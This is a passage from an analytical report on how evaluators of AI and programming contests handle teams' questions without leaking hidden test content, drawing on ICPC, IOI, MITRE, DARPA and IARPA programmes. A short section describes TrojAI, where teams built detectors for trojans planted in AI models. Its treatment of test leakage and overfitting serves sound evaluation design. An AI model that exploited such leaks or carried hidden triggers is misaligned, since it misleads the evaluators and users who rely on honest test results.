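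The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams, clarifies ambiguous problems publicly. Under its rules for the World Finals in November 2026, a contestant can claim that a problem statement contains an ambiguity or error, and the judges issue a clarification if they agree. Under the *Official Rules* of ICPC ECNA, one of its North American regions, the clarification goes to all contestants. Under ICPC Hong Kong's *Judging Notes* (2024), judges don't answer questions about algorithms or test data.

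At the Universal Cup finals (2026), judges can reply privately to one team, but only a public clarification changes the problem set. A careless private reply therefore can't change the task without the other teams knowing.

Refusing a question achieves little if teams can get the answer from the scoring system. IOI contestants can submit up to 50 solutions per task. For each part they haven't fully solved, they learn the number of one test case they failed and the general reason, such as wrong output or running out of time. A contestant could use this feedback to work out the test data, so the IOI counts it as cheating to exploit the test data in a highly data-dependent way. This applies only if the solution would do significantly worse on an equivalent set of test cases, such as one generated with a different random seed. An evaluator that gives teams scores during a dry run could adopt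 the same definition.

### Publishing a wider range than the test will use

Contests can avoid many refusals by publishing limits in advance. Under the ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), each problem statement gives the format and bounds for all input data, and the judges guarantee that every test case conforms to them. If the bound is a million numbers, a contestant doesn't need to ask whether any test has that many, because the program should be able to handle a million anyway.

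The International Planning Competition has a harder version of the problem. It tests planners, which are programs that take a goal and a description of the available actions and work out a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The organisers keep the problem domains secret until the teams have submitted their planners. But few planners support every feature of PDDL, the standard language the organisers write the domains in, so the organisers have to say in advance which features a planner needs. One such feature is the conditional effect, which an action has only in certain situations. For example, driving a truck also moves a parcel if the parcel is on board.

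If the organisers listed exactly the features that the secret domains used, teams could draw conclusions about the domains. A longer list reveals less, and teams don't need to ask whether a particular feature will appear, because they have to be ready for every feature on the list. But a team may then spend weeks adding a feature that no domain uses, and a small team may be unable to take part.

An evaluator of triage AI could publish that casualties may be any age from 0 to 90, that a scenario may have 1 to 12 casualties, and that any listed injury may or may not occur. If a team then asks about children, the evaluator points it to the published age range, using the same words whether or not the test includes children.

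The cost is easy to see in the earlier example of a test that uses four out of 12 families of scenarios. This table assumes that a team has 90 days and divides them equally among the families on the published list:

| Families on the list | Days for each family | Days spent on tested families |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 4 in the test | 22.5 | 90 |
| 8, including those 4 | 11.25 | 45 |
| All 12 | 7.5 | 30 |

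With the full list, two thirds of the team's work has no effect on its score. That work is still useful if the sponsor wants a system that can handle all 12 families, but it is wasted if the evaluator has padded the list with situations nobody cares about.

The evaluator should also fix the list before it chooses the test. If it fixes a list of eight families and then draws four of them at random, the list reveals nothing about which four it drew. Picking the four first and then adding four others to hide them would give away as much as four "no" answers.

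An evaluator can be vaguer about some facts than others. It should give a short, accurate list of the features a system needs to run, because it can't assess the decision-making of a system that crashes. It can give wide ranges for details that only affect how well the system performs, such as ages and injuries.

### Hiding which items count

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, used a different kind of camouflage in a 2011 contest for software that matches names despite nicknames, changes after marriage and different spellings (Miller, Richerson and colleagues, 2012, *International Multicultural Name Matching Competition*). It gave each team 8,666 names to look up in a list of 826,388 but scored only 266 of those lookups, and the teams didn't know this until the contest was over.

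The aim was to stop teams from matching the names by hand. Only about 3% of the queries counted toward the score, so a team would have had to check about 326 on average to correct ten that counted. This also makes leaking an item less harmful, because information about one random query has only about a 3% chance of affecting a team's score.

Miller and colleagues write that teams had no practical way to find out which names counted. This may be too optimistic, because teams could submit as often as they liked and see their scores almost immediately. One team submitted more than 1,000 sets of results. A team could have deleted its results for a block of queries and checked whether its score fell. One counted query was worth up to 1/266 of the total, or 0.38 points out of 100, which would show in a score with one decimal place. The paper doesn't mention anyone trying this.

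As a second defence, MITRE gave the teams an entirely new set of names after the main contest and 36 hours to submit results. Seven of the top ten teams submitted valid results, and all seven scored higher than before. Miller and colleagues concluded that none of them had tailored its software too closely to the first set. But since all seven improved, the new names may have been easier, which could have hidden a small amount of tailoring.

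MITRE could use so many decoys because it took most of the names from existing lists. At the same ratio, a triage evaluator with 100 scored probes would need more than 3,000 decoys, and experts would have to write them. A smaller number still helps. If half of the probes are decoys, a leak about a random probe is worth half as much on average. Decoys don't protect against a leak about the test's design, such as the fact that every scenario takes place in a desert.

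When teams ask which scenarios count, the evaluator must always refuse. Teams may then suspect it of choosing the scored scenarios after seeing the results. To address that suspicion, it can publish an encrypted list before the test and the key afterwards, as DARPA did in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

### What the evaluator must answer

Refusal should stop where it would make teams guess about things that the evaluation isn't meant to measure. Four subjects always need an answer:

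- **Permitted actions.** Teams need to know what their systems may do and what help they may use.
- **Input and output formats.** The evaluator should define every value that a field can take, including values that the test never uses.
- **The scoring formula.** This includes what happens to late, missing or invalid responses.
- **Errors and contradictions in the rules.** The evaluator should correct the published document as well as answering the question.

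When an evaluator answers a question about the rules, it should explain what they allow without revealing what the test contains. For example, the rules may not make clear whether a scenario can begin with no casualties. The evaluator should decide whether that is allowed and publish the decision. If it instead checks the test, finds no such scenario and replies "that won't happen", it has revealed test content in what should have been a clarification of the rules.

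### Newcomers and faulty items

One objection to this policy is that it is unfair to newcomers. A team that took part in an earlier round has seen the kind of scenario the evaluator likes to write. A newcomer who asks what kind to expect gets "no comment", so the experienced team keeps its advantage.

The evaluator can reduce that advantage by giving everyone what the experienced teams already have, such as old scenarios, old questions and answers, and a practice server. The IOI publishes its practice tasks before the event and gives all contestants a two-hour practice session on the grading system. This helps, but the experienced team still has the advantage of working software, and answering the newcomer's content questions would not change that.

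Another objection is that refusing to discuss the hidden scenarios hides faulty items, so a wrong answer key can go unnoticed until after it has been used to decide who passes. This is a serious worry, but questions sent before the test are unlikely to reveal such faults, because the teams haven't seen the items. Evidence of a fault appears when systems respond to the items.

In an early "beta" phase, MITRE rechecked some of the matches that its answer key had marked as wrong, found that they were correct, and added them to the key. It then took the contest website offline while it rescored every earlier submission. An evaluator could similarly check its key after a dry run by having experts review the probes on which several good systems' answers differ from the key.

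Teams can also report suspected faults without getting any information back. ICPC contestants can report an error in the test data, which they can't see, and the judges will investigate but may refuse to answer. A blind evaluator could send the same acknowledgement to everyone who reports a fault, and announce which items it corrected or removed only after scoring ends. If it announced at once that it had corrected the probe about the injured child, it would reveal that probe.

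After the test, the evaluator can be much more open. The IOI makes its test cases available to contestants after each competition day, hears appeals, and regrades every submission to a task if an appeal requires it. A programme with several rounds loses more by doing this, because it can't reuse a scenario it has released. If it doesn't have the resources to write new ones, it can ask an independent expert to review disputed items in confidence. The evaluator should acknowledge that this is weaker than letting the teams check for themselves.

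### A procedure for deciding

Someone who hasn't seen the hidden test should apply these steps in order:

1. Look for assumptions about the test inside the question. If there are any, reply only to a version without them.
2. Consider whether the answer would stay the same if the evaluator rewrote every scenario. If so, answer.
3. If the answer could change, check whether a published range covers the subject. If one does, refer the team to it, in fixed words.
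4. If no range covers it and a system could not run without the answer, write a general rule that would suit any test the evaluator might have set, and publish it to every team.
5. Refuse everything else in the same words each time, and remind the team to assume neither a yes nor a no.

The five invented questions from the start then come out as follows:

| Question | Could the answer change with the scenarios? | Reply |
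|---|---|---|
| May the system keep memory between scenarios? | No | Tell every team yes or no, and add it to the rules |
| Why did the server reject this action? | Perhaps | Explain any fault in the message's format, and otherwise refer to the published list of reasons for rejection |
| Is the score averaged by probe or by scenario? | No | Publish the formula |
| Will any casualty be a child? | Yes | "Casualties may be any age in the published range. We do not say which ages occur." |
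| On what day does the evaluation server open? | No | Give every team the date |

The only difficult case is when a team asks why the server rejected an action. A support engineer can run the team's message through a format checker that has no access to the scenarios. If the message is badly formed, the engineer tells the team what is wrong with it. If it is well formed, the engineer sends the published list of reasons the server may reject a valid message (for example, the casualty has died or the supplies have run out) without saying which applied.

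If the teams have the same format checker, the team could have predicted this reply from its own message, so the reply passes the test for a simulatable auditor. But a small leak remains, because the evaluator announces any server bug to every team. A team that hears no announcement can reasonably conclude that something in the scenario caused the rejection.

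## What should an answer log record, and what can it show?

An answer log lets an outsider work out what each team knew and when. An auditor will want to know whether every team got the same answers, which version of the rules applied on a given day, and whether any answer raised a score. UK clarification logs and the Cyber Grand Challenge's change table help with the first two questions. To help with the third, the log must also link each answer to the hidden scenarios it might affect.

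### A completed entry

In this invented entry, a team in a triage evaluation asks how to read a baby's age. The evaluator, the sponsor and any auditor can see the restricted version of the entry, but teams see only the public version.

| Field | Restricted version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 47 | 31 |
| Question as asked | "We have a separate model for babies. What age will it get for a six-month-old?" | Left out |
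| Question as published | "How does the age field represent a casualty under one year old?" | Same |
| Asker | Team C, by email | Left out |
| Kind | Interface | Same |
| Dates | Received 3 March, approved 9 March, sent 10 March at 14:00 | 10 March at 14:00 |
| Answer or refusal | "As 0. The field accepts whole numbers from 0 to 90. We do not say which ages occur." | Same |
| Possible replies | 1 (0 bits) | Same |
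| Author and reviewer | Both names | Left out |
| Recipients | All four teams, with the address used for each | "All teams" |
| Rule changed | Interface document 1.3, age field. Old text: "age in years". New text in 1.4: "age in whole years, 0 if under one". Reason: the old text did not cover babies. | Same |
| Hidden scenarios affected | 7 and 15 | Left out |

The log needs both wordings of the question because the evaluator may have changed its meaning while hiding the team's design. It needs three dates because readers couldn't tell from one date how long the team waited or whether the reviewer approved the answer before it went out.

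The counting bound uses "possible replies", the number of different replies the evaluator might have sent if it had drawn other scenarios. The evaluator can add up the bits to see when it has used up its allowance of content answers.

The reviewer, who knows the hidden test, should fill in the last field only once the wording is final, so that the list of scenarios can't influence the answer. Refusals need this field too, in case one turns out to have given something away. If the evaluator replaces a scenario, the reviewer has to recheck the old entries.

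### Why there are two versions

Publishing the last field would leak part of the test. Even if the field said "none", teams would learn that the test contains no babies. The public version should therefore omit the field from every entry, including the harmless ones.

If the public question numbers jump from 30 to 32, teams can tell that somebody asked a question the evaluator didn't publish, so the two versions of the log need separate numbering. The date a question arrived could also identify the asker if other teams know who had a practice session that day, so the public version gives only the release date.

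The evaluator controls the restricted version, so an auditor may wonder whether someone has edited it. As a safeguard, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the file every week. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and in practice any edit produces a different one. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise a team could guess the missing fields and test each guess against the hash.

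Mistakes should stay in the log with a dated correction beside them. DARPA did something similar with the results of its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a 2023–2025 contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The results page originally gave 70 as the number of artificial flaws in the final. DARPA corrected the number after a review and disclosed both the original figure and the review in an editor's note.

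### Spoken answers

An evaluator that follows its written procedure can still tell one team something useful in casual conversation. Staff should therefore log spoken answers on the same day, mark them as spoken and ask the team to confirm the wording. If an answer explains a rule, it should go to every team. Until every team has received it, the answer should be provisional, like the forum replies in the Subterranean Challenge.

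Teams will have many chances to talk to the organisers during the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge in November 2026. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), which cover the part of the contest with drones and ground robots, allow each team to appoint a representative to do this during runs. DARPA is stricter about conversations within a team. On some courses, a team's two crews must speak over radios that DARPA provides or, if they use their own, give DARPA an extra unit for monitoring. Staff members' replies to representatives need a written record just as much as conversations within a team need monitoring.

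A written answer is useful only if readers can tell when it applied. DARPA's *FAQ*, the public question list for the Triage Challenge, is undated and has no version numbers. In it, DARPA still tells self-funded teams that registration "will close November 13, 2023". DARPA also explains how it would divide the prize money in the first two years, but readers can't tell when it wrote that answer or which version of the rules it was explaining. The list does preserve one useful follow-up to a presentation at the kick-off meeting. Someone asked for the presentation's sources, and DARPA published the references.

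### Rule changes in the Triage Challenge

DARPA numbers or labels each version of the Triage Challenge rules, prints significant revisions in blue, and posts the latest version on its website and the teams' forum. It intends to release a draft at least nine months before each event and promises a final version at least three months before.

The "Final Version" of the systems rules for the last event is dated 24 August 2026, and runs begin 74 days later, on 6 November. DARPA therefore missed its own deadline by 18 days, unless it had already released an earlier final version. The qualification window for teams closed on 30 August, six days after the document's date.

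Even this version allows for further changes, and some may be necessary. In one passage, scenarios are expected to last no more than 30 minutes, while in another they are expected to last between 5 and 45. A team choosing batteries needs to know which is right. If it asks, the log's "rule changed" field should list both passages so that DARPA corrects both.

DARPA's *Data Competition Rules* (2026) cover the contest's other part, in which software predicts which patients will need life-saving treatment. Version 5, dated 20 May, left the time limits, the tie-breakers and the weights of the three tasks to later versions. Teams had to submit by 30 September, so DARPA needed to settle these points by 30 June to keep its three-month promise.

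Blue text helps a team find what has changed, but it doesn't show the old wording, the reason for the change or the question that prompted it. Because it marks differences from "past versions", a reader may not know which version introduced them. Dates can be wrong too. The cover of DARPA's *Interface Control Document Phase 3 Data Competition* (2025) dates its fourth revision July 2025, although teams couldn't begin qualifying for Phase 3 until that November. The date is probably a misprint for July 2026. Software that dates each version automatically would avoid such errors.

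### Rule changes in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge put a change table at the front of each document, with the version, date, affected sections and a short description. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) list five versions between 9 August 2023 and 29 March 2024, and give one email address for questions. Some descriptions are precise, such as one recording that a deadline moved to 3 October, but others are much less useful. The fourth version's entry includes "clarifications to all Sections", so a team would have had to reread the whole document to find what had changed.

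A version called "final" wasn't always the last. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) labels its second version, from 29 March, "Final Release", but a third version followed on 19 April.

For the final, DARPA released the first version of a new guide on 12 March 2025 and the second on 6 June, 20 days before the scored round opened. The change table in the *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives 14 sections a single shared description, which includes "Scoring updates and clarifications". To learn exactly how the scoring had changed, a team had to compare the two versions.

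DARPA was clearer about which document took priority. It had sent teams some technical notes on Slack, and it made these formal rules in the guide. In a conflict, the guide overrode earlier information about the final, and the competition's general Rules overrode the guide. The Rules were also supposed to contain the authoritative dates for each round, but Version 5 gave only "August 2025" for the final. To check the June date, a team would have needed a later version, if there was one.

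The guide also refers readers to sections 1.7.1 and 1.10, neither of which exists. A log that identifies rules only by section number could contain the same kind of error. Quoting the old and new text avoids this.

The log should also give the reason for a change. SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Slight scoring change, other reminders* (2024) is a good example. In it, the organisers of a contest on attacking and defending language models told all teams that several had complained about the scoring. The first team to guess a secret correctly earned 100 points more than the second, so the best strategy was to wait for the moment the contest opened, which was unfair to teams in inconvenient time zones. Readers of the message can still judge whether the change was reasonable.

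### Disputes about rules

A team may need the log quickly if it disagrees with a ruling. In the Triage Challenge's systems contest, a team leader must hand in a "Dispute Card" within 60 minutes of the end of a run, or within eight hours of receiving a score if the dispute is about scoring. On the last day, score disputes are due within an hour of the run. In the data contest, teams have 24 hours after receiving their data logs to email a score dispute. The Chief Judge's decision is final in both contests. Teams should be able to search the public log, because an hour may not be enough time to find an old answer in somebody's inbox.

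If the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge couldn't resolve a problem during a round, DARPA's leadership could either decide or put a list of options to the finalists on Slack. Teams had 24 hours to consider the options, then each team leader emailed a vote to DARPA, whose programme manager would break a tie. DARPA used this procedure to avoid the appearance of bias. In a blind evaluation, the description of the problem could reveal a scenario, and teams might vote for whichever option helped their own score. The log should therefore record the exact message and the votes, with access to the votes restricted.

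Published accounts of real disputes are rare. Order of the Overflow, which ran a 2020 hacking contest, describes one in which a team accused another of breaking the rule that repaired programs "should not be obfuscated", meaning deliberately hard to read. The organisers, who were already spending a lot of time checking repairs as they arrived, first reviewed the accused team's program superficially. In such cases, the log should record how thoroughly the reviewer checked, since a quick look deserves less trust than a full analysis.

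### Looking for a leak in the scores

After the evaluation, an auditor can use the last field to compare a team's scores on scenarios that the answers touched with its scores on the rest. This requires a record of each system's result on each item. The Triage Challenge's evaluation software stores every valid response with a case identifier, so an auditor could match those records to an answer log. AIxCC's public archive includes the program that calculated the final's scores from audit logs.

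In an invented evaluation with 200 probes, answers touched 40. A team gets 31 of those right (78%) and 104 of the other 160 (65%). The gap is 12.5 points, or about 13. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.775 \times 0.225}{40} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{160}} \approx 0.076$$

or 7.6 points. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −2 to 27 points, so the result is compatible with no leak at all and with a very large one.

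If answers raised scores on touched probes by 13 points, this test would detect the effect only about 40% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the leak would have to raise scores by about 21 points, or the evaluation would need about 530 probes with the same share touched. As with the counting bound, the uncertainty is greater if the 40 touched probes come from only a few scenarios.

A leak too small to detect can still change whether a team passes. If answers caused the whole gap, they would have raised the team's overall score from 65% to 67.5%, past a pass mark of 66%.

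### Easier probes

The gap might also have nothing to do with the answers. Teams may ask mostly about common injuries, which their systems would handle well anyway. If they instead ask about whatever gives them trouble, the touched probes are harder, and a real leak could produce no gap.

A better design is to keep a copy of the team's system from just before the answer went out and run both that copy and the later version on all 200 probes. The results might look like this:

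| Probes | Frozen version | Later version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 touched | 26 right (65%) | 31 right (77.5%) | 12.5 points |
| 160 others | 96 right (60%) | 104 right (65%) | 5 points |

The frozen version already did 5 points better on the touched probes than on the others, so the answer can't explain that part of the gap. The later version improved on the other probes too, probably because the team kept working, but it improved by 7.5 points more on the touched probes.

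This removes the main bias, but 40 probes are still too few. An extra gain of 7.5 points is only three probes. Suppose that in the later version, six touched probes change from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, while 12 of the others change from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The standard error of the extra gain is then about 6.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 21 points.

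The auditor should also separate answers by kind. The answer about babies' ages may raise scores on scenarios 7 and 15 because the system can now read the input, as the evaluator intended. A gain after a content answer is more suspicious, although the team might have been working on that subject anyway because of a poor dry run.

Frozen copies of teams' systems are fairly easy to collect when teams already hand over their software, as in the Triage Challenge's data contest. The AI Cyber Challenge held three unscored rounds before its final, and the third opened on 5 June 2025, the day before the date on the revised guide. Copies of the systems from that round would have served as pre-revision versions. If a revision changes the message format, the evaluator has to convert the older system's messages, or that system will fail just because of the format. The evaluator should withhold the results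 from the teams until the last round is over.

### When every team has the answer

If an evaluator accidentally tells only one team something, an auditor can compare that team's scores with the other teams' scores. Broadcasting an answer to every team removes that comparison. Scores on the probes the answer relates to may all rise, and the auditor can't tell from the final scores whether the answer helped or the probes were easy.

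A baseline system that never receives any answers can help show whether the touched probes were simply easier. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, used standard tools in a similar way to judge how hard the contest's tasks were. They ran an ordinary bug-finding program and two AI repair agents on the final's 63 planted flaws. The program found 34, and the agents correctly repaired 31 and 33. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisers of future contests enter their own baselines. In a triage evaluation, if a baseline also did 13 points better on the touched probes, that would suggest they were easier, though probes that are easy for one system may be hard for another.

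Zhang and colleagues also found that the contest's records mainly served live monitoring and scoring, which made it harder to study later why systems behaved as they did. They advise organisers to plan for later analysis from the start. An answer log needs the same planning, because it is too late to freeze a system once its team has read the answer.

### Conversations outside the log

A log contains only what people put in it. If a staff member hints at a flood during a taxi ride and doesn't report it, the log will look the same as if the hint had never happened. The log also doesn't show what a team already knew from an earlier round, or whether it used an answer it received.

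The evaluator can check for careless logging by asking each team, after the evaluation, to list the spoken answers it remembers. Suppose staff logged 30 answers, teams list 20, and 15 are on both lists. Staff logged three quarters of the answers that teams remembered, which suggests that the 30 logged answers are about three quarters of the total, or about 40 answers in all. The two lists together contain 35, so about five are probably missing from both.

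This estimate assumes that staff and teams forget independently of each other. That assumption fails for improper hints, because the person who gave the hint and the team that benefited both have a reason to leave it out.

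## How can questions be controlled when evaluators and teams build the system together?

A written question channel only controls what teams learn if they have few other reasons to talk to the evaluator. In a joint research programme, teams and evaluators are in contact for months because their software has to work together. A team can learn about the hidden test from a shared file or a planning meeting without asking a question.

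### What In the Moment's evaluator had to share

DARPA wanted the evaluator for its In the Moment program to supply the software for running scenarios, in both development and testing. The evaluator also had to provide documents with the medical and military knowledge the probes would require, and help the developers convert them into a form algorithms could use. The right-hand column of this table lists possible risks, not known leaks.

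| The evaluator's duty | How it could reveal the test |
|---|---|
| Agree on a data format for scenarios | A new field suggests that some scenario uses it |
| Supply the knowledge documents | A late addition about burns suggests a burns case |
| Review the scenarios and probes that developers write | A reviewer asks for more cases like the hidden ones |
| Report each system's strengths and weaknesses after the dry run | The report names situations that will return in the final test |
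| Attend meetings and working groups | Someone who knows the test answers from memory |

DARPA couldn't simply have dropped these duties. It wanted the evaluator to join the reviews to learn enough about the developers' work to test it. If the evaluator and developers hadn't agreed on a format, the evaluation would mostly have measured which developers' software crashed.

DARPA planned eight three-day meetings of all the lead researchers over 42 months, about one every six months. If the first took place at the start, the fourth would fall in month 18, between the dry run in month 16 and the final Phase 1 evaluation in month 19. Developers would then have three days with the evaluator's staff when a hint would be most useful. DARPA also planned "bi-monthly" meetings with each team, and working groups on specific topics as needed.

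The solicitation is unclear about who would write the test scenarios. In one passage, the algorithms answer probes in scenarios designed by the characterisation teams, but in others the evaluator is expected to provide new scenarios. The characterisation teams also had to give the algorithm teams their software and example results from practice scenarios. A characterisation team that also wrote test scenarios would therefore be helping the algorithm teams prepare for its own test. DARPA did not specify, in describing the evaluator's duties, whether the people reviewing developers' scenarios could also write hidden ones, or when contact should stop before a test.

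The policy group could also pass information from the evaluator to the developers. DARPA asked it to recommend documents to the evaluator and to advise the developers on policy and rules of engagement. An adviser who had just helped the evaluator choose a document about treating enemy wounded might then stress that subject to a developer without meaning to reveal anything.

### A contract that encourages sharing

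DARPA required all the contractors to sign an information-sharing agreement within three months of starting. Its sample clause calls for a "free and open information network" among them. The clause is sensible for a joint project, but it has no exception for the hidden test.

The clause does protect confidential information, but only if a contractor receives it in writing and clearly marked as confidential. If a member of the evaluator's staff mentions a flood scenario over dinner and asks the developer to keep it quiet, the clause doesn't require the developer to do so. Even a marked document has limited protection. The recipient may use it only for the In the Moment research effort, but that effort includes tuning an algorithm.

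DARPA made the evaluator responsible for negotiating the agreement, so the evaluator was well placed to add an exception. (The signed version may have had one.) A suitable exception could have three parts:

- The evaluator does not share hidden test material, and the other contractors do not ask for it.
- A contractor that receives such material, in writing or in conversation, reports it within one working day and does not use it.
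- If a developer says it cannot do its work without some hidden detail, DARPA's programme manager decides.

The last part resembles the sample clause, which sends disagreements between contractors to the programme manager. The other two are based only on reasoning. The duty to report is probably the most useful, since the evaluator can replace a leaked scenario only if it knows about the leak.

### Formats and the evaluator's own questions

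A shared data format can leak test content even when everybody follows the contract. Suppose the first version has no field for pregnancy. While writing a hidden scenario, the evaluator's staff realise they need one, so they add it and send the new version to every team. The teams can now guess that a casualty will be pregnant.

As with the published range of situations, the evaluator should fix the format before writing any hidden scenarios and make the writers stay within it. If a scenario needs a field that the format lacks, the writer has to change the scenario or save it for a later round. The same rule can apply to the knowledge documents.

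The evaluator also asks questions. "How does your system handle pregnant casualties?" may be a natural question in a review, but it reveals to the team what the evaluator is thinking about. The evaluator could instead give every team the same questionnaire, written from the published range by someone who has not seen the test. In meetings, staff who know the test could listen without commenting. These remedies, too, are based on reasoning, and the second would make reviewers much less helpful to developers.

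### SAIL-ON: sharing the software that makes the test

DARPA faced a more serious version of this problem in SAIL-ON, a programme for AI systems that must cope when the rules or conditions of their world change. For example, sevens might suddenly become wild cards in a poker game. One group of contractors would build "novelty generators", software that creates such changes, and another would build the systems that had to respond.

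DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) required the group that created the tests to make the changes in them hard for the tested teams to predict. It also required that group to give the teams its software, documentation and technical support for the evaluations, so the teams would have had the software that generated their own tests.

That can work if the generator is so unpredictable that having a copy doesn't help a team predict the next situation. DARPA therefore preferred generators that create new situations to ones that pick from a long prepared list, which a team could eventually learn. But a team that has the generator can still produce thousands of examples and train on them. Its score would then show how well its system handles the kinds of changes this generator makes, and might be weak evidence of how it handles changes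 that nobody had programmed.

The teams also knew the categories of change. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), a working group in the programme developed eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The contractors then divided each level into easy, medium and hard. A team could prepare for all 24 combinations without knowing which rule would change.

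A team describes the test of its Monopoly player in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021). An independent evaluator, which DARPA funded separately, ran trials of 100 games against three opponents it had programmed. The evaluator introduced a change during one game and kept it for the rest of the trial.

The player won 76% of its games when nothing changed. It scored between 75% and 90% at detecting one kind of change, but only between 32% and 52% at detecting the other two. If the team had been able to predict the changes, it would probably have detected more of them. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that sharing the categories did not let the team predict the changes, since the detector may have been poor.

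DARPA also required teams to specify in their proposals what their systems would need to be told during a test, such as that a change had occurred, and to explain how they would keep these hints to a minimum. Any hint would then go through the software interface rather than a conversation. An evaluator could run each system with and without the hint to measure how much difference it makes, which isn't possible with an informal spoken hint.

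### TrojAI: fewer reasons to talk

In TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, teams built software to detect "trojans", hidden behaviours planted in an AI model that appear only in response to a certain trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST ran the teams' software on models hidden from the teams, with no network connection during the run.

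NIST gave the teams example code to build on, so they didn't have to work out the interface by talking to NIST's engineers. It also ran a "smoke test" server, which tried each team's software on a few models from the public training data. If the software crashed there, the team and NIST could discuss the fault freely, because the team already had the models.

This is the best documented answer to the invented question "Why did the server reject this action?" A triage evaluator could give the same help on its practice server and refuse to debug anything on the hidden scenarios. If a fault appears only in a hidden scenario, someone who knows the test could write a new public scenario that causes the same fault with different casualties. The new scenario would still reveal the technical feature that caused the crash, but not the medical decision.

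NIST sent each team the logs from its own runs and shared them with nobody else. An evaluator that does the same should restrict what a team's program can write to its log during the hidden test. Otherwise, the program could describe the hidden scenarios there, and the evaluator would send that description to the team.

### What TrojAI told its teams

NIST sent news about the rounds to a shared mailing list. When a round on object detection opened in March 2023, Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told all participants that the round's models had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, a standard image collection. He also linked to the example code they had to use. This was information about the test's design, but it probably added little to what teams could learn from the 121 training models they received for the round.

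Teams learned more from the leaderboard. They could submit software roughly every 12 hours, so a team that used every opportunity would get about 60 scores in a month. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this allowed "a sort of manual gradient ascent", in which a team keeps whichever changes raise its score. NIST therefore kept a second hidden set, the holdout, to check whether scores on the first were misleading.

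After the first round, the organisers reported in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) that several teams had also met the success criteria on the holdout set, and concluded that the participants had not collectively overfitted the test set. They then announced that they would publish both sets, which let newcomers study the same material as everyone else before the next round. The evaluator for In the Moment could have treated its dry-run scenarios the same way. Once those scenarios are public and will not be used again, staff can discuss a system's mistakes on them in as much detail as the team wants.

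The evaluators could not tell from the holdout set whether teams had specialised in one type of test, so they ran the software from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from all three. Some software that did well in its own round did poorly in the others. One team's entries in the third round performed well on that round's models but badly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's software became more general with each round.

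Reese and colleagues concluded that keeping the data hidden was crucial for blind testing, although teams found it difficult to package research software to run unattended. They also reported that detectors could easily overfit to the training data or to the characteristics of a particular round. TrojAI is good evidence that tools can replace many technical conversations, but none of the lessons concerns informal contact, so it doesn't show what to do about the conversations that remain.

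In the Moment would have had more questions that example code can't settle, because its contractors were still deciding which human attributes to measure and how to represent them. TrojAI's teams could work from a fixed task, with known inputs and a probability as the output.

### Separate staff

An evaluator can divide its staff into integration engineers, who help the teams, and scenario writers, who know the hidden test. The engineers can then talk freely about the format and the software because they don't know the scenarios. The In the Moment program barred any company from holding both evaluation and development awards, which separated the companies but did not divide the staff within the evaluator.

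The case for dividing them rests on reasoning. The nearest documented practice in these programmes concerns companies. In SAIL-ON, DARPA allowed a company to bid both to build generators and to build the systems under test. It required all bidders to disclose conflicts of interest and explain how they would avoid conflicting roles and unfair advantages. An evaluator could require a similar plan from itself, with names:

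| Role | May see the hidden test | May talk to teams |
|---|---|---|
| Integration engineer | No | Yes, about the format and software |
| Scenario writer | Yes | No, from the day the first hidden scenario exists |
| Reviewer of answers | Yes | No |
| Manager | Only if necessary | Yes, about rules and schedules |

The engineers still have to tell the writers what the format can do, but the writers should not tell the engineers why they want to know. Even if a writer only asks whether the software can show a casualty under water, the engineer learns something they could accidentally reveal in the next meeting. The writers need their own copy of the software and documentation so they can check for themselves.

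Medical experts are harder to keep separate. DARPA asked the characterisation teams to find their own triage experts for development, while the evaluator would supply others for the tests. This keeps the experts who answer the hidden probes away from the developers, as long as the two sides don't hire the same people. Combat medicine is a small field, so the evaluator should ask its experts whether they are advising any team, and replace those who are.

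A small evaluator without enough people to fill all these roles should give priority to keeping scenario writers out of meetings with individual teams. A careless remark in a private meeting helps only one team, and perhaps nobody else ever finds out. At a meeting of all the teams, everyone present hears the remark, and staff can send it in writing to those who missed it.

### When contact should stop

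A freeze on contact with teams should start for each person when that person first learns about the hidden test. Freezing contact only in the last two weeks before the test may be too late. If the writers finish the hidden scenarios three months before the test and keep attending meetings, a team could have ten weeks of useful contact with them before the freeze. Integration engineers who have not seen the hidden test can keep helping until the end, and teams will need them most in the final days.

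Changing the order of work can achieve more than a freeze. The evaluator could write 40 scenarios, stop all contact about content, collect the teams' finished software and then draw ten scenarios at random. Earlier conversations could not have revealed which ten. If somebody had described one of the 40 to a team, that scenario would have only a one in four chance of appearing in the test.

This protects the draw, but a team that had heard about many of the 40 scenarios would still get an inflated score, because it would do better on any ten of them than on scenarios outside the set. The method also costs more, because the evaluator pays for 40 scenarios and uses ten, although it can keep the other 30 for later rounds if they stay secret.

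In the Moment could not have frozen everything before the test, because each algorithm team first had to tune its system to a new target. The evaluator could have frozen the code and allowed only the tuning. During tuning, teams would need a way to report technical faults, but they would not meet with anyone who knew the held-out probes.

I have no documented case of such a freeze working in any of these programmes.

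### Putting NIST between the two sides

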